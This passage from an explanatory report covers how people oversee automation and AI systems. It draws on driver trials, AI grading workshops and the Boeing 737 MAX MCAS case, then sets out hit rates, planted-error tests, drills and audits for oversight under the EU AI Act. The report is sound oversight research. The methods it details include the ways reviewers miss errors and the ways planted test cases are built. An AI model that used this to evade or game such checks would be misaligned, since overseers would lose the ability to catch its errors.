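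Sixteen of the drivers received written instructions and 60 had classroom training. The researchers told them all to supervise continuously and to intervene whenever necessary, and gave examples of what the car could not handle, such as objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away too often or for too long got reminders.

The test car followed another vehicle for 30 minutes. That vehicle then changed lanes, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The obstacle had also been visible for a few seconds from a crest further back. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

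Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it, some without putting their hands on the wheel. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference.

Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed, but they rated their trust afterwards, so the crash may have influenced their answers. Inattention also played a part, as about 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road in the half-hour before.

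Because every driver received instructions, the experiments can't show how many crashes the instructions prevented. Each driver also faced only one harmless obstacle. But many drivers still expected the car to react to objects, even though they had been told it might not. They probably learned more about their role from half an hour of smooth driving than from the briefing. Similarly, a radiologist who sees a CT tool make no obvious mistakes for three months may conclude that her checks are a formality, even if her job description says otherwise.

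Supervising a task can also make people slower to act than doing it themselves. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, when they supervised the automation than when they drove manually.

Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build a car that does not rely on its driver or make it unmistakable that the car only assists. Both options give the driver a simple role. The second also limits how much of the driving she can safely leave to the car.

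### What people asked for when they oversaw an AI system

Most of the research on pilots and drivers concerns automation in general, and there is much less evidence on how well people who oversee AI systems understand their role. A radiologist usually has more than three seconds to react, and an AI tool may make errors that are harder to see than a bag on the road. The closest evidence comes from the 2025 grading workshops by Faas and colleagues, where participants oversaw marks given by OpenAI's o4-mini language model.

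After trying the job, four groups of three discussed what they needed and designed an interface on paper. They wanted a clear role, insight into the AI's abilities and decisions, a meaningful contribution, and contact with colleagues, students or the AI itself. They had different ideas about who was responsible for a wrong mark, because the task left this unclear. Some would have finished the work in their free time because they felt any error would be their fault.

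To protect their role as overseers, two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark and kept only a button to finish the whole task, because approving marks one by one had drawn people back into grading. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them to make the role clearer, even though its members would have liked to choose when to do each. One proposal was to have overseers send a test back to the AI with new instructions instead of changing the mark themselves.

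These designs could reduce performance somewhat. An expert who sees a wrong mark can usually correct it faster than she can explain the problem to the AI. Without a decision on each test, the university also has no record of which marks anyone checked. A hospital whose radiologists must sign every report could not copy this design, though it could leave out a separate "accept" button for the tool's flag.

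Faas and colleagues also warn that accurate information can mislead people about their job. If the screen shows how many tests an overseer has not re-graded, she may conclude that she should re-grade them all. A radiologist who sees that she has opened 30 of 300 explanations could likewise conclude that she should open the rest.

The workshops are weak evidence that such designs improve oversight. The 12 participants were students and researchers aged 20 to 32, and almost none had graded with AI before. Nobody tested whether the paper designs helped people catch more errors.

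### What Boeing did not tell its pilots

Showing overseers less can cause serious harm if it leaves out a fact that defines their job, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward on the wings, could push the nose up too far in certain manoeuvres. MCAS, the automated function described earlier, countered this by moving the stabiliser to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

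*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains why most pilots had never heard of MCAS. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote it, drawing partly on findings by accident investigators and an international panel of aviation authorities. One of Boeing's main aims was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the new one without simulator training. After a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees recorded a concern that emphasising MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing function called Speed Trim.

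In March 2016 Boeing expanded MCAS so it could act at lower speeds. A few hours after approving the change, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 argued that the function operated only far outside normal flight. The Committee could not establish whether he knew about the expansion. The FAA agreed to the removal.

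Boeing's chief executive later defended the omission by saying "we don't add more information than what is useful for the pilots". The principle is reasonable, and one flight offers some support for applying it here. The day before the first crash, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on the same aircraft. A third pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, so at least one crew could deal with the fault using an existing procedure.

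Boeing had assumed that any crew would do this within four seconds, as they would for a familiar stabiliser fault. But the sensor failure also set off several warnings that seemed unrelated, and MCAS could start again five seconds after pilots had corrected it. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the Committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA.

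The captain who landed safely did not record that his crew had used the switches, so the next crew lacked that clue too. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board.

Eight days later, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that described the symptoms and the procedure without naming MCAS. It named MCAS in another message on 10 November. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 still crashed the following March, killing 157 people, after another sensor fault set off MCAS. The late notices did not make up for the faulty design or the lack of practice. The FAA (2022) listed several safety issues in its review, including the single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser.

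Boeing eventually changed its position. In October 2019 its chief engineer for commercial aircraft told Congress that pilots wanted more information and that Boeing would add it to the manuals. According to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*, the company agreed in January 2020 to back simulator training before pilots flew the aircraft again.

The pilots needed to know that MCAS, an automated function, could move the stabiliser without their command, act against them repeatedly and stop only if they cut the power. They did not need to read its software. An overseer should always be told about any function that can act against her and how to stop it for good. The hospital's clerk therefore needs to know whether "stop" ends the agent's whole task or only its current action.

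The case also shows why a provider should not decide alone what counts as useful, since Boeing stood to save money if pilots needed less training. Suppose a vendor updates the CT tool to move unflagged scans down the worklist as well as flagged ones up. The vendor may call this a refinement, but a bleed the tool misses will now wait longer, so the hospital should treat the update as a change to the radiologist's job.

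### Responsibility and control

After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA overemphasised the pilots' part in them, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. They had authority over the aircraft, but they had little time and had not practised for what was happening.

Elish calls the person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. She argues that a human operator can similarly protect a technological system by absorbing the blame for a failure, even though the operator had little control over the system.

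To prevent harm, a person needs ability, which includes knowledge, skill and time, and authority, which includes permission and working controls. If she lacks either, blaming her is unfair. It is also ineffective, because it gives the people who could have prevented the harm less reason to change anything. Her responsibility should extend only as far as her ability and authority, and the rest should fall on whoever has the control she lacks. Frank Flemisch and colleagues similarly argued in 2012 that designers should keep ability, authority, control and responsibility consistent with one another.

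If applied too simply, this rule would reward ignorance. The chief project engineer of the 737 MAX, who was responsible for its design and certification, told the Committee that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a slow response could be catastrophic. If not knowing excused him, companies could protect their managers by keeping them uninformed. People with the authority to find something out should also be responsible for doing so.

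The test-track drivers are a harder case. It seems fair to hold them responsible, because they had a brake, a steering wheel and instructions, and they were looking at the obstacle. But when more than a quarter of instructed people fail at the one moment they have to act, the job is probably badly designed. A company that keeps using the design after learning this should carry much of the blame, even if a particular driver was careless.

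Sharing responsibility may make some overseers less careful, but it may also help them concentrate on their own part. One workshop participant felt safer making decisions because the responsibility was shared, while others felt so responsible that they tried to check everything. These reactions don't show which arrangement catches more errors.

A hospital can apply the rule by going through the radiologist's duties one at a time. If she must notice when images stop reaching the tool, her screen has to show when that happens. Otherwise that duty belongs to the IT staff who can see the connection's status.

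### Four remedies

**Written role descriptions** are easy to produce, and the other remedies depend on them. They work best if they name actions. "Read an unflagged scan as if the tool had not seen it" is more useful to a radiologist than "exercise appropriate oversight". But Victor and colleagues' results suggest that people can receive a clear description and still act on a different one. A description should also list the time and powers that come with each duty, so that it does more than make the radiologist easier to blame.

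**Training with deliberate failures** lets people experience failures they would otherwise only read or hear about. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported a laboratory experiment in which 24 participants used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated plant. Participants who had encountered rare failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. The experiment was small and did not involve a modern AI system, but it addresses the test-track drivers' problem, which was that half an hour of supervision had given them no practice at intervening.

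Practice may also help overseers handle surprise. The Committee cites a 2016 dissertation which concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event. The hospital could have the radiologist practice on old scans that the tool mostly gets right, with some wrong flags and missed bleeds mixed in. If the tool fails too often in training, she may learn to distrust it in general.

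**Displays of who is in control** help if they work and people notice them. Boeing considered adding a light to show when MCAS had failed to activate, but dropped the idea. Pilots would at least have learned from the light that MCAS existed. Another alert was meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error kept it from working on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. Boeing had known about the error since August 2017.

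Since the pilots in the eye-tracking study often missed mode changes, a small label in the corner of the radiologist's screen is unlikely to be enough. Pilots who hand over the controls say so aloud, and the other pilot confirms it. The hospital's software could similarly require the radiologist to confirm that she is taking back the 40 routine scans, and alert a colleague if she doesn't respond.

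**Asking overseers to state their duties** can reveal misunderstandings before they cause harm. The hospital could ask each radiologist the four questions from the table, separately and without notes, and compare their answers with those of the safety officer and IT staff. The comparison could expose a gap like the one in the hiring case, where each overseer could leave the problem to the other.

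There is little direct evidence that such a check prevents errors, and the test-track drivers might well have passed one just after their briefing. The hospital should therefore repeat it after a few weeks of normal work and use concrete cases, such as "The tool has not flagged this blurred scan. What happens to the patient if you do nothing?" A wrong answer can come from a gap in the hospital's planning rather than in the radiologist's memory. If three radiologists give three different answers about who reads the unflagged scans at night, the hospital has probably never decided who should.

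## Testing whether the arrangement works

Radiologists who can recite their duties may still miss the CT tool's errors at the end of a long night. To find out whether they do, the hospital has to count the errors they catch, first on old scans before the tool goes into use and then during real shifts.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and rejecting a correct output is a false alarm. An overseer's hit rate is the share of wrong outputs she rejects, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she rejects.

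These terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to oversight. They separate an overseer's sensitivity, which is how well she can detect errors, from her response bias, which is how readily she reports an error on given evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity is

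d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60% and −1.75 for 4%. An overseer who rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 4% of correct ones therefore has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.75, or 2.0. If d′ is 0, she rejects correct outputs as often as wrong ones, so her checks are worthless.

Suppose her manager tells her to be stricter, and she starts to reject 80% of wrong outputs and 12% of correct ones. Her d′ is still about 2.0, so she has become more suspicious but no better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. The hospital may want this change if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, but it should not credit the change to a new display or a training course.

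Accuracy, the share of all an overseer's judgments that are correct, can be high even if she catches no errors, as long as errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, someone who accepts every output is right 95% of the time. An overseer who catches 60% of the errors and rejects 4% of the correct outputs scores slightly lower, at 94.2%.

According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. An auditor can't learn much from that figure, or from a low rejection rate, without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

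### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A clerk has eight hours to check 1,000 letters that an AI agent has drafted, and 50 of them are wrong. A colleague looks again at every letter she rejects, corrects the wrong ones and sends out the others, so a false alarm costs time but does not harm a patient. The hospital is considering three displays:

- **A, the short view.** The clerk sees the letter and the main facts of the booking.
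- **B, the full explanation.** She also sees why the agent chose this appointment.
- **C, the short view with detail on doubtful letters.** Software marks 150 letters as doubtful, and the clerk gets the explanation for those only. They include 35 of the 50 wrong letters.

| Display | Seconds per letter | Letters checked | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Errors caught | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
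| A | 20 | 1,000 | 60% | 4% | 2.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| B | 40 | 720 | 70% | 3% | 2.4 | about 25 | 8 |
| C | 20, plus 40 for each doubtful letter | 1,000 | 80% on doubtful letters, 60% on the rest | not measured | not measured | 37 | 7.2 |

The full explanation makes the clerk better at judging each letter she reads, but she only has time to read 720. About 36 of those are wrong, and she catches 25 of them. Another 14 wrong letters go out unread. B would have come out ahead in a laboratory test with no time limit.

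If she needs t seconds per letter with display B, she can check 28,800/t letters in eight hours. One in 20 is wrong and she catches 70% of those, so she catches 1,008/t errors. When t is 33.6, this equals the 30 she catches with A. The hospital should therefore prefer B only if it can get the time per letter below 33.6 seconds, for example by shortening the explanation without lowering the hit rate.

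With display C she catches 28 of the 35 errors among the doubtful letters and 9 of the 15 among the rest. This result depends on the software marking the letters most likely to contain errors. If it picked 150 letters at random, they would contain only seven or eight errors, and she would catch 31 or 32 in total. The hospital would then be paying for 100 more minutes of work than with display A to catch one or two more errors.

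Poor marking can also do harm. Suppose the clerk relaxes when a letter has no mark, and her hit rate on those letters drops from 60% to 50%. With good marking she still catches about 35 errors. With random marking she catches 27, fewer than she would without the software. Under this assumption, C beats A only if the doubtful letters include at least 17 of the 50 errors.

### A test for each aim

Langer and colleagues, in their report on the Dagstuhl seminar, list several things to measure: whether overseers detect and override wrong outputs, whether they follow the protocol, and how the arrangement performs in the long run. They also suggest comparing different designs and combining figures with interviews. For the CT tool, the hospital could set up its tests like this:

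| Aim | Test | Result that calls for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists catch the tool's errors | Planted errors | The hit rate is lower than the hospital assumed when it chose the tool |
| Oversight reduces harm | Old scans, read by the tool alone, radiologists alone, and both together | Both together do no better than the tool alone |
| The work fits the time | Seconds per scan, hit rate by hour of the shift, a workload questionnaire | The hit rate drops in the last two hours |
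| People know their roles | Questions about concrete cases, which each person answers separately | Two people each think the other is responsible |
| Alarms reach someone who can act | A drill from radiologist to developer | The alarm waits in an inbox that nobody reads |

Planted errors let the hospital check overseers' judgments against known answers, and they give overseers practice. The EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when a system rarely fails, and it recommends Threat Image Projection, a technique from X-ray screening, as a model. The software inserts realistic but fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed each one.

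The hospital could insert old scans with confirmed diagnoses into the radiologist's worklist, some with a wrong flag and some with a bleed that the tool missed. The software must identify a planted scan as soon as the radiologist signs her report, so that the report never enters a patient's record. It should also delay a planted scan if an urgent one is next in line. But if the software never plants errors on busy nights, the hospital learns nothing about the hours when it has most reason to worry. The hospital could test those conditions in rehearsals with a full worklist of old scans.

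Planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a flag on an obviously healthy scan would inflate the hit rate. The hospital also needs many of them. If it plants three per shift, it has 60 after 20 shifts. If radiologists catch 36, the measured hit rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 71%. The hospital would need about 350 errors with each display to tell reliably whether a new display raises the rate from 60% to 70%. A small department could pool its results with other hospitals that use the same tool.

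Unfair outputs are harder to plant because someone first has to decide what counts as unfair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker treat that decision as a precondition for measuring how well people detect unfairness. An overseer may also notice an unfair output and let it pass. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more inclined to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones. Employees tended to put their company's interests first. If overseers let planted unfair outputs through, the hospital should ask them why before it redesigns the screen.

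**Second checks of accepted outputs** let the hospital find real misses. Someone who re-examines only rejected outputs will find false alarms but never a miss. With display A, the clerk accepts 932 letters, of which 20 are wrong. A colleague who checks 100 of these at random will find about two wrong letters on average, but about one time in ten she will find none, so one clean sample is weak evidence. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making sure the sample covers different groups of people.

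**A comparison with no oversight** can show that oversight makes results worse. In the letter example, a colleague protected patients from the clerk's false alarms. Suppose there is no colleague, and the clerk spoils every correct letter she rejects while trying to improve it. With the short view, she misses 20 wrong letters and adds 38 of her own, so 58 go out, compared with 50 if nobody checked. With the full explanation, about 45 wrong letters go out, so B now beats A. The hospital needs to know what happens to rejected letters before it can choose between the displays.

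Few hospitals would switch off oversight for real patients to make this comparison, but they can replay old cases, as long as the radiologists have not seen them before and work under realistic time limits. The published experiments on explanations can help hospitals choose which displays to try, but they don't show this department's hit rate with this tool.

**A drill** follows one alarm through the whole chain. The safety officer plants eight wrong flags that all appear to come from scanner 3, tells the provider's management that a drill will take place that month, and records the time of each step:

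1. A radiologist overrides the flags and reports them.
2. The safety officer's deputy notices that they share a scanner.
3. The clinical lead decides whether to suspend the tool there.
4. The provider's contact passes the images to a developer.
5. The developer reproduces the fault.
6. The radiologists on the next shift learn of the decision.

Suppose the report takes five minutes, the deputy sees it after three days, and the provider's contact opens the message nine days later. Faster reporting by radiologists would save almost no time, but a second contact at the provider could save more than a week. At least one drill should also start at night, when the clinical lead is at home. A drill is the only test in the table that involves more than one of Gaube and colleagues' layers of oversight.

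### An experiment on measuring control

Asking overseers whether they feel in control takes a minute, much less than some of the other measures, so it would be useful if their answers matched what they achieve. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, compared the two in an experiment at TNO, a Dutch research organisation.

They ran it in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared that they would run out of beds for COVID-19 patients. Twenty-one people without medical training played a physician who had to send each of 16 fictitious patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. Participants first did this alone, and then worked with an AI agent in three ways, in random order:

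- The agent gave information and advice, and the participant decided.
- The participant assigned some of the patients to the agent.
- The participant's instructions went to the agent beforehand, and it decided about every patient.

The researchers measured three kinds of control. For subjective control, participants rated how much they had felt in control and how content they were with four of the decisions. For normative control, a medical expert determined which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines for triage. For moral control, the researchers compared decisions with what each participant had said earlier about the relevance of a patient's age, gender, marital status and profession.

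Only 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines overall, partly because there were too few beds to follow them for everyone. Compliance was highest when participants divided the patients with the agent, and next highest when the agent advised them. It was lower when the agent decided alone, and no better than when participants had no agent. Participants' ratings of their own control and of their contentment with the decisions did not differ significantly between the designs, so a hospital that collected only these ratings would have missed the difference in compliance.

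The measure of moral control did not work. Scores were close to zero in every design, and Van den Bosch and colleagues believe their way of asking about values was unsuitable. Guideline compliance is also an imperfect measure. A team can comply by luck, and some participants deliberately broke the guidelines for one patient to save a bed for a sicker one later. They complied better across the whole group of patients, but each such decision would count as a failure in a simple tally of violations.

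A simulation with twenty-one laypeople cannot show which design suits a real emergency department. Everyone also worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement with the agent. The experiment is more useful as a warning that questionnaires cannot replace a count of errors. Hospitals should still ask overseers how the work feels, since people who felt less involved when the agent decided alone might not stay attentive for long.

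### Testing an agent together with its reviewers

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, present a method for working out how much human review an AI agent needs. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Their method, READY, starts from an oversight policy, a rule for when a person steps in. An example is "a clinician reviews every case in which the agent's confidence is below 80%". Among the policies on offer, READY selects the one that

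minimises C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ Y

where π is the policy, C(π) is the average cost per case including human time, R(π) is the share of cases that the agent and its reviewers together complete successfully, and Y is the share that the organisation requires. The organisation defines success. It might require that the agent cite the right evidence as well as reach the right answer.

READY then freezes the policy and tests it on new cases, because someone who tries 50 confidence thresholds on the same cases will probably find one that looks good by luck. The policy qualifies only if the results on the new cases statistically support the required reliability. If none of the available policies is good enough, the organisation learns that it should not deploy the agent under any of them.

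Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In one kind of audit, the agent had to check a patient's records to see whether acute kidney injury developed within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gave a verdict and a confidence value, and the policy determined whether the verdict was accepted or the case went to a clinician.

Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. If a review takes ten minutes, GPT-5.4 would take up 16 more hours of a hospital's clinician time per 1,000 audits. An agent needs less human review if the cases it gets wrong are easy to pick out, and you can't tell whether they are from its accuracy alone. Display C also depends on those cases being easy to pick out.

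A target of 76% still allows almost one audit in four to be wrong, so the figures illustrate the method and are not grounds for using either system clinically. When people only accept or take over finished work, READY can compare policies by replaying saved runs without a reviewer present, so the result also depends on what the organisation assumes about its reviewers. Suppose an agent gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 120 of those are among the cases that go to a clinician. If clinicians correct all 120, reliability is 92%. If they correct 60% of them, it is about 87%, and lower still if they also change some correct verdicts to wrong ones. A hospital could plant errors to measure how often its clinicians actually correct them, and use that rate in the calculation.

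### What an auditor can verify

A hospital can use these tests to measure how well its overseers perform, but not to determine whether they perform well enough to satisfy the law, because Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight without setting a hit rate. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2026) describes a central difficulty in choosing between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which take a lot of resources and have to fit the context.

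An earlier version of their argument, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), gives examples of items for an auditor's checklist, such as whether there is a stop button, whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether someone has told her about her tendency to trust AI outputs too much. A hospital could pass on every item even if its radiologists accept every wrong flag.

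In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded which errors the overseers detected and overrode. This requires people who know how to run such studies, and results from one field, such as radiology, may not apply to another, such as hiring. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist leaves the answer unclear.

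Some duties are hard to test by either method. For example, the Act expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias. An auditor can check that a radiologist knows the term, but that does not show that she resists the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the Act divides responsibility for this problem unevenly between providers and deployers, so an auditor who visits only one may miss part of the arrangement. Fairness is hard to test for a different reason, which is that it has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

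Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify in hindsight whatever it did as the best possible option. Small businesses without a compliance department would face the most uncertainty. Standards bodies were still working on the details when the 2025 version appeared.

A hospital can guard against excuses in hindsight by writing down, before a test, which hit rate it will accept and why. An auditor can then compare the date of that document with the date of the results. Several other facts are also open to inspection without any agreed definition of "effective":

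- **Whether the controls work.** The auditor presses "stop" on a test copy and sees whether everything halts safely. She overrides an output and follows it to the patient's record to see whether the change survives.
- **Whether overseers may use them.** Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. According to the EDPS, advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. The auditor should therefore interview overseers without their managers.
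- **Whether they have time.** She compares the staff rota and the number of outputs with the seconds per output in the hospital's own tests.
- **What the organisation rewards.** In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, the EDPS reports that targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.
- **What the tests found.** She reads the raw results, including those from tests that went badly, and checks what the hospital changed afterwards.

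Sterz and colleagues connect the Act's override and stop requirements with two of their conditions for effective oversight, causal power and self-control. The checks on controls, permission and time test for much the same things. They can show that oversight is impossible, for example because the stop button does nothing, but showing that it succeeds requires counting the errors caught.

The auditor also needs some independence. The EDPS summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to limit or rotate the terms of people in such positions, so that they don't get too close to the organisation they inspect. Laux also proposes that organisations disclose the results of empirical tests of their oversight. A hospital that expects to publish its hit rate may be tempted to plant easy errors, so the auditor should choose some of the planted cases herself.

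### When to repeat the tests

A test result describes particular people working with one version of a system. Langer and colleagues leave open how often an organisation should repeat its tests, but mention system updates and staff changes as possible occasions. The hospital does not have to run every test each time.

After **a model update**, the hospital should replay old scans through the new version and collect the new errors, because overseers who have learned to spot the old ones may not recognise these. It should then plant some of the new errors and measure the hit rate again. The hit rate can fall without leaving patients worse off. Suppose an update to the letter-writing agent reduces the wrong letters from 50 to 20, but the remaining ones are harder to spot and the clerk catches only 30% of them. Fourteen wrong letters now get past her, compared with 20 before. The hospital should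 keep the update and improve the display.

After **a change of staff**, the hospital needs to test the new overseer with planted errors and questions about roles, because her performance is hard to judge from the department's average. If the safety officer or the provider's contact leaves, the hospital should repeat the drill, because alarms may still go to the old address. Having fewer staff on a shift also counts as a change, because radiologists who are as skilled as before may have 25 seconds per scan instead of 40.

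**A change of use** requires the most work. If the hospital starts using the CT tool on children, neither the tool's old error rate nor the radiologists' old hit rate applies, and the hospital has to collect new test cases before it begins. The same is true if the tool starts clearing scans that a radiologist used to read, even though the software and the patients haven't changed.

Overseers' behaviour can also change when nothing else does. The hospital should keep planting a few errors throughout the year and watch the logs for signs that overseers have stopped checking, such as approvals that take two seconds or an override rate that falls towards zero. Either sign, or a serious incident, is a reason to test early.
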